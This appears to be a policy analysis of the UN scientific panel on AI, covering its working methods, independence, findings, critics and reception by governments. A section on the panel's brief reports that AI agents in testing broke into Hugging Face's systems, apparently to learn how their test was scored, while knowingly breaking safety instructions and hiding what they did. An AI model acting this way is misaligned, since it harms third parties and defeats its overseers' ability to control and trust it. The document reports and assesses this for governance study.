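Bengio explained the panel's methods to governments at a meeting in June. UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), an automatic transcript, is the fullest public account of those methods. The members chose seven subjects, set up a working group for each, and ranked the groups they wanted to join. In each group a volunteer kept the work on schedule and circulated drafts, but had no extra say over the content. All members could read every group's drafts and attend its meetings, and the whole panel met online once a week.

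In April the members met in Madrid for three days and agreed on the report's structure and scope. They also formed an editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, to make urgent decisions about the text. By then most members had two or three panel meetings a week on top of their jobs. Ressa told the Assembly that there had been "moments of hair-tearing frustration", though she said differences between nations had not been the hardest part.

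These arrangements leave unresolved the questions that governments left open in the resolution, such as whether members can vote on a finding or what happens when a member has a conflict of interest. The panel does not appear to have published rules of procedure or a conflict-of-interest policy. The EU asked about conflicts of interest and disagreements at the June meeting, noting that many members had ties to technology companies, AI laboratories or national research institutes.

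Some safeguards are public. Members must disclose their interests. The UN has given them the status of "experts on mission", which it uses for people who work for it without being staff, and its regulations on conduct apply to them. Each has formally promised not to take instructions from any government or other outside source, but that promise doesn't prevent a scientist from writing favourably about his employer's products because he likes them.

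The July report, for example, has a one-page box on open-source AI that describes the Llama models as "powerful" and also names Gemma and GigaChat. Meta makes Llama, Google makes Gemma and Sberbank makes GigaChat, and the panel has one member each from Meta, Google DeepMind and Sberbank. The box also names models from companies with nobody on the panel, such as DeepSeek and Mistral, and any survey of the subject would include Llama. Nothing suggests that the three members wrote the box, but readers can't find out who did or whether those three stepped aside, which a published rule would have settled.

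### Staff and money

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) lists 21 people in its secretariat. Nine of them, including Amandeep Gill, come from the UN's digital office. The others are three editors from the United Nations University and nine "rapporteurs" from UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union, and the UN's human rights office, industrial development agency and peacekeeping department.

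The three editors answer to the panel on the content of its reports and to their university only for administration. No similar note explains whom the rapporteurs answer to, and their job is not described. This matters little if they only took minutes, but if they drafted text, several UN agencies contributed to a report that governments had wanted them to stay out of.

Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund funded the panel or gave it in-kind support. The secretariat acknowledges that the panel could not have done its work without their support, but has not published the amounts. Germany and the Omidyar Network had also funded the advisory body.

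The UN was short of cash. Governments pay late or not at all, and until this summer the UN also had to return unspent money that it had never received. If governments owed it $100 million and paid $80 million, and the UN spent $75 million, it had to give back $25 million although it had only $5 million left. On 30 June the General Assembly agreed, as a trial, that the UN need return only the unspent money it actually holds. Guterres announced the change the next morning at the press conference where he introduced the panel's report.

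There is no public evidence that the shortage delayed the panel, but it probably limited how often members could meet in person. The panel relies on UN resources that were already stretched, and its members met once in Madrid and more than 60 times online. Bengio told the Assembly that more in-person meetings were "vital" and asked governments to pay for them.

### Writing and reviewing the preliminary report

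At the launch on 1 July, Ressa said the members had written the report in about a month and a half, using figures through May (UN Transcripts). All 40 members are its authors, and the editors from the United Nations University helped with the drafting.

Nobody outside the panel appears to have formally reviewed the report. The members say wider consultation with outside experts will follow, and in June Bengio was still talking about "potentially setting up" a way to do this. Members could consult colleagues informally, and the working groups could read one another's drafts, but then the reviewers were also the authors. The 2026 Safety Report, by contrast, had gone through several rounds of outside comment.

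The haste shows in small mistakes. The Safety Report appears twice in the list of 386 references, under different numbers. A list of international forums includes the Global Partnership on AI as the "OECD–general purpose AI partnership", apparently because somebody expanded the abbreviation GPAI wrongly. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, where "unilateral" should presumably be "unanimous". None of these mistakes changes a finding, but a careful outside reader would have caught all three.

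The panel's members write that the report represents a "broad consensus" and that no member has to endorse every point, but they explain little else about how they handled disagreement. They describe disputes among researchers, such as whether the time AI saves on single tasks will add up to faster economy-wide growth, but don't show where they disagreed among themselves.

Ressa's account of the process makes this gap more serious. She said that consensus had pushed the text towards the centre, and called the result "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". The summary warns that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes". All 40 members could accept "may", whether they thought a catastrophe very likely or barely possible, so a minister can't tell from that sentence how many of them are worried.

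### What the report found

| Area | A finding on this subject |
|---|---|
| AI science and trajectories | Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months |
| Uses in science, health, education and agriculture | AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes |
| The economy | Young workers in exposed jobs lost ground in the United States, but not in Denmark |
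| Security, systems and the environment | Nobody has a standard way to measure AI's energy and water use over its whole life cycle |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Extra training can make a model up to 51% more persuasive |
| Culture, personal autonomy and child safety | About 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexual deepfakes |
| Management, governance and reliability | There are over 40 types of governance instrument, and few measure real-world effects |

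The figures on the pace of progress went out of date fastest. In November, Anthropic reported that its new Claude Fable 5.2 model had scored 74.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, compared with the 45% that governments had read about in July. The panel's general point, that AI's abilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to measure them, has held up better.

The figures on concentration should last longer. The United States has 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters, China has 15%, and all other countries share the remaining 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese ones 35 and the rest of the world 13. Companies made 91% of these models. The panel concluded that private firms therefore make many of the decisions about safeguards and release, and that most governments depend on systems they can't inspect.

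The finding on jobs is weaker. One study found that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI had fallen by roughly 15% compared with other workers. Danish data showed almost no effect on employment, hours or pay. The panel treats the difference as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be right, but the results could also differ because the studies covered different periods or measured exposure differently. The panel is on safer ground elsewhere in the report, where it says that research doesn't yet allow a clear conclusion about jobs.

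On health, the members explain when AI helps as well as whether it does. The eye screening in India saved people's sight because a network of clinics already existed to treat those whom the software flagged. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". A health ministry could use either example when deciding whether to buy a product, but a report on frontier risks would have little reason to include such evidence.

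The panel also listed seven subjects on which it couldn't draw confident conclusions. Besides jobs and growth, they include the risk that terrorists will use AI to make biological weapons, the environmental harm from AI and whether governance measures work. This list may be the most useful part of the report for research funders.

It is unclear whether July's document was the first annual report that governments had asked for. The UN's earlier FAQ says the panel would present its "inaugural annual report" in Geneva, and the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* says the "next annual report" will be ready for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. But Bengio told the Assembly that the first annual report would come in 2027, and the United Nations (2026), in its press release, called July's text initial work ahead of a "first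 comprehensive report" that year. If Bengio is right, the panel hasn't yet delivered the main thing in its mandate. Calling it stalled would still be harsh, because it gave governments a substantial report in time for the Geneva meeting, but the report due in May will be a better test of its progress.

### Breadth against depth

The panel's report is much broader than the 2026 Safety Report. It covers benefits as well as harms, and it includes older, task-specific AI, such as software that looks for eye disease. It also has far more on languages, children, and countries that buy AI but don't build it.

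It did all this in about 40 pages. The chapter on the economy is little more than a page long. Bias and privacy, which Bengio had left to the UN panel, get only a few sentences each in the chapter of main findings. The report treats the environment mainly as a gap in the evidence. The two reports do divide the work, but so far the UN panel has covered its share only thinly.

Bengio helped to lead both assessments, which makes the division between them easier to manage because he knows what each is planning. It also means they aren't independent checks on each other. The UN report cites the Safety Report at least six times, including for the evidence dilemma and for the point that outsiders mostly see the safety tests that companies choose to share. A minister who finds the same warning in both may therefore be reading one assessment repeating the other.

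He has much less control at the UN, where he shares the chair with Ressa and did not choose the other 38 members. The UN report reflects more than his interests. Ressa has spent a decade campaigning against disinformation on social media. One of the eight main findings is about the erosion of a "shared reality", and another is about human rights.

### The brief on the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that hosts open AI models. The panel's first thematic brief covered the incident and came out on 21 September, about two months later, which is very fast for the UN. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published a short investigation sooner, in August, but it could examine the agents' behaviour directly, while the panel's mandate limits it to existing evidence.

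The timing also suited the politics, because world leaders were arriving in New York for the Assembly's most important week. To meet that date, the panel released an "advance unedited version". *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), the press release for the brief, mentions no outside reviewers. The resolution does not require any, and two months would have left little time for a proper round of comments.

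The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had long warned that this could happen when a system has a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. Bengio said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

The panel took two lessons from the incident. The immediate one was that basic cybersecurity had been poor and safeguards weren't keeping up with what AI can do. The more serious one was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. If that is right, better passwords and firewalls won't be enough, because a future agent might understand the safeguards and plan around them. The members therefore concluded that stopping this incident doesn't show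 that people can reliably control agents today.

How alarming this is depends partly on what the agents were trying to do. METR found that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how their test was being scored, a far more modest goal than gaining power. But an agent that breaks into another company to do better on a test has still ignored its instructions, and few people would have expected such a modest goal to lead to a break-in. The panel separated what had happened from what might happen later. It neither predicted a severe loss of control nor treated the uncertainty as reassuring.

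The members were less cautious about governance. They suggested that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", which in UN usage is the Security Council's responsibility. They also reviewed how aviation, medicine and cybersecurity manage dangerous systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. They did not explicitly recommend the same measures for AI, but it would be hard for readers not to infer that recommendation.

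### Other briefs

In its July report the panel had named the environment, child safety and governance instruments as likely subjects for briefs, and the EU had suggested nine topics in June. Neither list included loss of control as such, although the panel had kept the right to respond to events. The panel's second brief covered how countries can build the ability to use AI, which was closer to what developing countries had asked for.

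*Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a notice from UNIN, a network of UN staff who work on innovation, listed the panel's brief on 20 November. The panel found that a country can benefit from AI without building frontier models, and that tools for particular tasks in health and farming already have documented benefits. It warned against judging a country only by its computing power or the number of people it has trained, because expertise, local data and the ability to test a system matter too. A model's safety protections are sometimes easier to get around in languages with little training data, and the panel found that a government can check this itself using test questions written with native speakers.

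The briefs on the environment and child safety do not appear to have come out yet.

### Why the panel makes no recommendations

Reporters at the July launch kept asking for recommendations, and one asked why the panel hadn't proposed an international body to test new models before release. Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) quotes Bengio's answer that recommendations would make the work very politicised and "pollute" the panel's ability to provide evidence. Ressa said staying out of policy made the report usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila".

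Bengio argued that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts. He cited the wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example, and said that people who had seen it had advised the panel to keep science and policy apart. But the IPCC doesn't make recommendations either, and the UN panel avoids such fights mainly because it has no plenary.

A reporter from the news agency AFP argued the opposite, saying that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate change, that this hadn't worked, and that many of its scientists had therefore started telling governments what to do. Bengio replied that the Global Dialogue exists to discuss policy and that members can argue for policies outside the panel, as he and Ressa both do. In any case, the resolution forbids the panel to prescribe policy. Developing countries may not have fully accepted this limit. In June the Group of 77 asked whether the report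 would include "concrete and actionable recommendations".

The members didn't always keep to the rule. They wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which is plainly a recommendation. They also wrote that the Global Fund on AI, which Guterres has proposed, "may help", and that a platform based at the UN is "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and AI developers. The UN would run that platform, and the UN office that promotes such ideas also coordinates the panel's staff. The members may simply have thought these were good ideas, but a panel trying to prove its independence from the UN should not have praised UN projects in its first report.

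### Does the definition hide the people responsible?

*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio 2026) objected to the definition of AI in the panel's report. The OECD's 2019 definition described systems that work towards "human-defined objectives" and that people design to operate with some autonomy. The OECD dropped both phrases in 2023, and the EU's AI Act later restored the reference to design. The UN panel defines AI systems as machines that "perceive, learn and act", and adds that modern ones "learn from experience represented by data". Its definition doesn't mention objectives or the people who set them.

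This could matter in practice. Suppose a city buys software that decides which families social workers should visit, and it keeps picking poor neighbourhoods. If the software "learned from experience", the result sounds like something that happened to the city. A definition that mentions designers and objectives leads people to ask who chose the data and what they told the system to look for. Salvaggio worries that governments will copy the wording into their laws, as has already happened with the OECD's definition.

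He also points out that the panel contradicts its own definition later in the report, where the members state that the main causes of harm are decisions about design and deployment. Other passages support that statement by describing AI persuasion as "engineered, not inevitable" and tracing the power over safeguards to a few private firms. Readers of the whole report will know that companies make these choices, but a definition is the part most likely to be quoted alone.

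Salvaggio is less convincing on where the wording came from. He attributes it to Bengio's concern with AI that acts in unexpected ways, and thinks such warnings work as free advertising for the industry. But computer scientists were already defining machine learning as learning from experience in the 1990s, long before Bengio began campaigning about risk. Adding "that people design and train" to the definition would meet most of the objection without requiring any member to change their view of the risks.

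### Does the report establish the panel's independence?

One week after the launch, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, published the most thorough criticism so far, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. The researchers say they found no evidence that anyone has captured the panel, but they object that outsiders cannot check whether anyone has.

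Critics object that the panel names its donors without giving amounts or conditions. They also find it awkward that three rich governments and a fund built on technology wealth support a panel that warns about the concentration of AI in rich countries and companies. The panel has published neither its members' declarations of interest nor any account of who reviews them. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations in a searchable database, and the World Health Organization discloses them before meetings. Even the IPCC, which keeps them confidential, has a standing committee that reviews them.

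Tucker and colleagues were also unsure whether governments can filter the panel's text or set its agenda. Governments cannot filter the text, because none of them approves it. Their influence over the agenda is less clear, because the panel wrote that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". This offer may only be a courtesy to the governments that created the panel, but it gives up some of the panel's freedom under the resolution to choose the subjects of its briefs.

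Tucker and colleagues also object that the panel criticises companies for testing their own models and then relies on company evidence. This is partly fair, since the panel cites Anthropic's own publications on cybersecurity. But the forecast they single out, on how quickly the tasks that agents can complete are getting longer, comes from METR, which doesn't develop models. They call such evidence "developer-adjacent", a label that would cover nearly everyone with the access needed to test a frontier model. They are right that the panel should explain how it weighs each kind of evidence.

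They also argue that the report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk ahead of everyday harm, in line with the research interests of some prominent panel members. The report's coverage makes this doubtful, since most of its eight main findings concern inequality, concentration, information or rights. Their case is stronger on emphasis, because the panel's website gives as its "central warning" that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's capabilities, and the first brief was about loss of control. The panel has not explained how it chose the warning or the brief's topic.

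The claim that the panel neglects existing law seems weaker. Tucker and colleagues wanted the panel to say more about the EU's AI Act, UNESCO's ethics recommendation, the Council of Europe's AI convention and China's rules on algorithms. They fear that calling current rules inadequate will encourage governments to act by decree, as the US Commerce Department did in June when it forced Anthropic to switch off two models worldwide for 18 days. But the panel also wrote that most of the necessary instruments already exist and that the open question is how to apply them.

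Tucker and colleagues propose that the panel publish summaries of its meetings and its method for reaching conclusions, including how it handles minority views. They say it should present competing positions and state how confident it is in each finding. They also want a standing committee on conflicts of interest that can make members step aside, pooled funding that nobody can tie to a particular report, and a clear separation between the panel's scientific work and the UN's digital office.

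Most of this would be easy to do. The members could publish their method and declarations before the next report without asking governments for anything. Publishing meeting summaries would be harder, because scientists may speak less freely if their employers or governments can read what they said. Pooled funding would need several donors to give up credit for their gifts, and moving the secretariat would bring back the argument that governments avoided in 2025.

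The panel does not appear to have replied publicly to either article. Ressa came closest to answering them before either appeared, in her June speech to the Assembly. She acknowledged "the pull of governments and the pull of a heavily industry-funded field" and said the members had felt it and "held the line". She may well be right, but the critics were asking for a way to check this.

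## What governments did with the reports

Neither the Safety Report nor the UN panel may recommend policies, so outsiders can judge the reports' influence only by what governments wrote and did. The weakest evidence is a citation in an official text, which commits a government to nothing. It is stronger evidence if officials use a report to justify a rule or programme, though they may have wanted the rule anyway. The strongest evidence would show that a report changed a government's decision, but that would take minutes, drafts or a frank account from someone who was present.

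| Evidence of use | Safety Report | UN panel's reports |
|---|---|---|
| An official text cites it | California's frontier AI policy report | Statements by the EU and other governments in Geneva |
| Officials used it to justify a rule or programme | California's 2025 AI law, mostly indirectly; research priorities agreed in Singapore | Guterres and the Group of 77 used it to support proposals, but no known rule rests on it |
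| Somebody has shown that it changed a decision | No known case | No known case |

The bottom row is only weak evidence that the reports changed nothing, because few governments publish how they reached a decision and the UN panel's first report is five months old.

### The Safety Report at the summits

Britain timed every edition of the Safety Report for an AI summit. In Seoul in May 2024, ministers from 27 countries and the EU named some abilities that could make an AI model severely dangerous, such as evading human oversight or helping a terrorist group make a biological weapon. The interim report, published four days before the summit opened, covered both dangers. But diplomats usually settle most of a summit text in advance, and the Bletchley declaration had already mentioned biotechnology and loss of control. The report probably supported a position these governments already held.

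The Paris summit of February 2025 came thirteen days after the first full report. The leaders' statement praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits and noted the voluntary promises companies made there, but it did not mention the report. The report had a section on the environment, one of the statement's main subjects, so its scope doesn't explain the omission. Britain, which had paid for the report, and the United States both refused to sign the statement. Britain complained that the statement did too little on national security.

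Bengio presented the second edition at the New Delhi summit in February 2026. The United States had declined to back it and was hostile to the wider project. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) quotes Michael Kratsios, now the White House science and technology director, saying "We totally reject global governance of AI" shortly before the leaders' statement was due.

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva, starting on 21 June 2027. Even if Britain commissioned a third edition in January, it would probably come out about three months too late for the summit.

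### Laws and codes

The reports' influence is easiest to trace in California. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill on the most advanced AI models and asked a group of experts to study the subject. One of the group's three leaders, Carnegie Endowment president Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had signed the 2023 proposal for an international panel on AI safety. The group's report of June 2025 cites the Safety Report and, like it, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects on society. State senator Scott Wiener then expanded another bill, SB 53, to follow the group's recommendations, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

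California's SB 53 requires AI developers to tell the state about four kinds of critical safety incident, including a loss of control that kills or injures somebody. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*, write that these provisions draw on both the state's report and the Safety Report. The findings at the start of the law credit the state's experts, so the Safety Report probably contributed mainly through them. Those experts had many other sources, and California's politicians were arguing about such a law before the first full edition of the Safety Report existed. The Safety Report seems to have helped justify the law, but nobody has shown that the law would have been different without it.

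The Safety Report's influence on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is harder to judge, because some of the same people worked on both. The code, published in July 2025, helps companies comply with the AI Act. It asks developers of the most capable models to assess four risks, all of which the Safety Report covers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Bengio chaired the group that drafted the code's measures for reducing such risks, and Daniel Privitera, the lead writer of the first full Safety Report, was a vice-chair.

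But the report can't have given the EU this list. Negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, five months before even the interim report, and the Act's preamble already mentions weapons, cyberattacks and problems of control. The report may have helped the drafters decide what to ask of companies. A citation would add little evidence either way, since Bengio and Privitera could tell their colleagues what they knew.

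According to the Brookings article, participants in the July meeting also said that the Safety Report's three categories of risk appear in Chinese AI law and guide efforts there to track risks. If so, a report that one government pays for has influenced the rules of a country that regulates many of the leading AI companies outside the United States. The article doesn't name the law, and researchers had been dividing AI risks into accidents, misuse and structural effects since at least 2019, so Chinese officials could have found a similar scheme elsewhere.

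Singapore is a smaller but firmer example. In 2025 its government hosted scientists who agreed on a list of research priorities for AI safety, explicitly building on the Safety Report. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, presented the list to other governments in July 2026 as part of her country's work on AI risks. The list guides research but doesn't bind companies or governments.

### Who came to Geneva

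Unlike the Safety Report, the UN panel had a meeting of governments set up partly to receive its work. Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, chaired the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Guterres told delegates that 193 nations were taking part. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the official summary counted delegations from 163 countries, with more than 60 ministers and 3,000 participants. Even 163 is far more governments than any of the AI summits or the Global Partnership had brought together.

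The presidents of Estonia and Georgia and the prime ministers of Luxembourg and Eswatini spoke. China sent its minister of industry and information technology, Germany its digital minister, and Britain its minister for the Indo-Pacific and for equalities. No G7 leader spoke in the government sessions, and the United States sent Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office.

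### How governments received the panel's report

The panel presented its findings on the first morning, before any government spoke, and delegates found a copy on their chairs. After Bengio and Maria Ressa spoke, one member from each of the seven working groups gave a short summary. The United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, an automatic transcript of the session, records Ressa saying that an AI model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. She argued that the ability to find such flaws helps both the people who repair software and the people who attack it, and that nobody in the room could guarantee who would win.

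Some speakers went further than the report. Bengio said that in his own opinion the world was on a "seriously dangerous" path and that "Member states and the public need to wake up". Song Haitao, a Chinese member who presented the findings on governance, said China had been able to empower developing countries through its cooperation with the UN. He spoke in Chinese, so the interpretation or automatic transcript may have distorted the remark. But as a member serving in a personal capacity, he would have done better not to praise his own government while presenting a joint report.

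Governments then had three minutes each to speak, or five for leaders and regional groups, and the organisers cut off the microphone when time ran out. By a rough count of the transcripts, ten of the 56 governments and groups that spoke in the two government sessions mentioned the panel. The ten included the EU and the Group of 77, which together speak for well over a hundred countries. China, France, India and the United States did not mention it. Neither did Germany, one of the panel's funders, although its minister supported the EU's statement. Some speakers may have cut a reference to save time, so the count is better evidence of governments' priorities than of who had read the report.

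Most of the ten simply welcomed the report. The Group of 77 said it gave scientific support to concerns that developing countries had raised for years, above all that computing power, data and expertise are concentrated in a few places. The group then called for more money to help developing countries build their own AI capacity, a demand it had made long before the panel existed. Saudi Arabia's minister said that two countries hold 90% of the world's computing power for AI. He gave no source, but the figure matches the total for the United States and China in the panel's report.

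The EU made the strongest case for the panel in a written passage that its speaker left out. The full text, published as *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), argues that governments are making major decisions based on "projections, on advocacy, on competitive pressure" and that the panel can give them a factual baseline. The text also calls "peer-reviewed" evidence the only solid basis for policy, a standard that the July report, which apparently had no outside review, doesn't meet.

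Guterres had used the report to support his own proposals before the panel presented it. In his opening speech he drew three warnings from it, about speed, the concentration of power and the loss of shared truth, and then set out his own priorities. One was a pledge for companies to test AI systems for safety before letting children use them, and never to leave a child in distress without human help. The panel had documented harm to children, so this comes close to using its findings to justify a programme. But companies can ignore the pledge, and Guterres said it built on earlier work by the UN and its members. His proposal that AI companies publish their energy and water use can't have come from the published report, because he made it two weeks before the Dialogue.

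Germany's minister, Karsten Wildberger, announced in Geneva that his country would set up an institute to evaluate advanced AI systems. The reports might have influenced this, since both warn that testing is unreliable and depends heavily on the companies. But he mentioned neither, and Britain and the United States have had such institutes since 2023, so there is little reason to credit either report with the decision.

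### Capacity first or safety first

Before the Dialogue, the organisers spent six months consulting governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

The speeches in Geneva explain why. Malawi's minister said his country faced unreliable power, expensive data and devices, and poor digital skills, but had to meet the same standards as everyone else. He described the choice as "Accept unacceptable risks or be left behind." Indonesia's minister summed up her position as "capacity before compliance". A warning that tests of diagnostic tools are unreliable is little use to a health ministry that can't run them. It first needs people who can run the tests. Most UN members are developing countries, so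 a ranking by governments will reflect such problems more than a ranking by companies or campaign groups would.

The governments that put capacity first also cared about safety. Eswatini's prime minister said voluntary principles were not enough, and Luxembourg's prime minister wanted binding international rules where such principles fell short. Bahrain is exploring a study for a global AI treaty.

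Still, the ranking is awkward for the panel, because its central warning, that safeguards can't keep pace with AI's abilities, mostly concerns the countries and companies that build the most advanced systems. The UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that the Dialogue's co-chairs found four areas of emerging agreement: AI's promise for development, the gaps between countries, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation. This short official abstract mentions neither the panel nor its central warning.

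The Dialogue ended with that summary by the co-chairs and no decision by governments. Its purpose was to exchange views, so governments could not adopt rules in Geneva in response to the panel's findings. They moved faster on building capacity, and more than 20 have nominated centres for a UN network that will share expertise, an idea that dates back to the advisory body's 2024 report.

### One more meeting

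The panel's members serve until February 2029, but governments have agreed to only one more Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, where the panel will present its next annual report. It also has to write a report in 2028, for which governments have scheduled no meeting. The co-chairs can still brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. Those briefings are for diplomats in New York, and most of the ministers, companies and campaigners who came to Geneva would not be there.

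The panel will deliver what Bengio calls its first annual report to the second Dialogue, at about the same time as the review of the Global Digital Compact, when governments may decide whether to continue both bodies. The panel doesn't need governments' approval for its text, but it has a clear reason to avoid offending them that spring.

Amandeep Gill, whose UN office helps to run the panel's secretariat, told the Geneva meeting that the Dialogue "cannot be just one or two iterations". His office will take over coordination of the second Dialogue from the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO, so it will organise both the panel's report and the meeting that receives it. Governments had been reluctant to give that office the panel's secretariat. Guterres, who proposed the panel's members and promoted its work, leaves office at the end of December 2026, and his successor may care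 less about the panel.

### From safety to growth

A better panel could have fixed some of these problems, but it could not have stopped powerful governments from changing what they wanted to talk about. Kraus (2025), in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*, traces this change through the G7. In 2023 its members wrote a code of conduct that asked AI companies to test for biological threats, among other things. Their 2025 statement on AI and prosperity doesn't contain the word "safety". The names of the AI summits changed too, from the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley to the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi.

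Kraus thinks the Trump administration is a major cause, but not the only one. France joined Germany and Italy in opposing EU rules on general-purpose AI in late 2023, a year before Trump's re-election. By then France had a promising AI company, Mistral. One of its co-founders, a former French digital minister, was warning that strict rules could kill it. Competition with China and lobbying by larger companies also encouraged opposition to strict rules. Kraus lists the Safety Report among a few exceptions to the trend.

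The American government openly wanted the discussion to focus less on safety. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, credited Vice President JD Vance with trying to move it "from safety to opportunity" in Paris a year earlier.

The second edition of the Safety Report showed that the evidence of risk had become stronger over the same period. If a lack of evidence had been the main obstacle, governments should have become more worried about safety, at least in public. The strongest objection to this argument is that evidence of AI's benefits was growing too, and ministers had to weigh both. The Safety Report covers only risks, so it could not help them compare the two. The UN panel also covers benefits, so its reports may be more useful to a government that has already decided to promote AI.

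The change was not complete. At their June 2026 summit in Évian, France, G7 leaders called for AI systems that are safe for children by design and for measures against AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. They also discussed sharing information about AI incidents. But they had invited the heads of AI companies to lunch, and their texts left out the Hiroshima process that had produced the code of conduct.

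### The United States and China

The United States had voted against the panel's members in February but still came to Geneva. Strickland spoke about growth, the spread of AI and protecting liberty. She did not mention the panel before her time ran out, according to the transcript of the second day, the United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*. She argued that companies, unlike governments, know the state of AI development, and that voluntary cooperation between them is the only approach to AI security that can move fast enough.

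A serious objection to scientific panels is that the US government, which has the most power over the leading companies, needs them least. In June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the federal government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. An official with that access may know more about a new model than the 40 members of the UN panel, who have to work from existing research. Most other governments lack this access, so the panel's evidence is more useful to them, but they can do much less about its findings.

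The US government has left some room for cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, described the administration as "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" but saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes. Both reports cover these harms, so American officials could use the evidence without endorsing the bodies that collected it. Helberg said the administration had not yet decided how to proceed.

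China started its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a Shanghai conference in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it there in July 2026. Its provisional headquarters is in Shanghai, and Chinese officials describe it as a way for countries to develop AI together. It isn't a scientific panel and doesn't compete directly with the UN's reports. But it promises help with capacity, which governments had just ranked first in the UN's consultation. Ministers with small staffs may give it attention that would otherwise have gone to the Global Dialogue.

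So far it has offered little. Participants in the Brookings meeting said it had no Western members and few African ones, and some saw it as more of an "optics exercise" than a source of clear commitments. In their view, China had done more for other countries by releasing open models than through diplomacy. In Geneva, China's minister still called the UN the main channel for governing AI and invited the delegates to Shanghai.

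The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which aims to secure supplies of chips and minerals and had 24 members after a summit in June. It isn't a scientific body either, and some of its members also support the UN panel. Costa Rica and Spain had led the talks on the panel's terms, and Costa Rica joined Pax Silica in June. El Salvador also joined that month, less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Global Dialogue.
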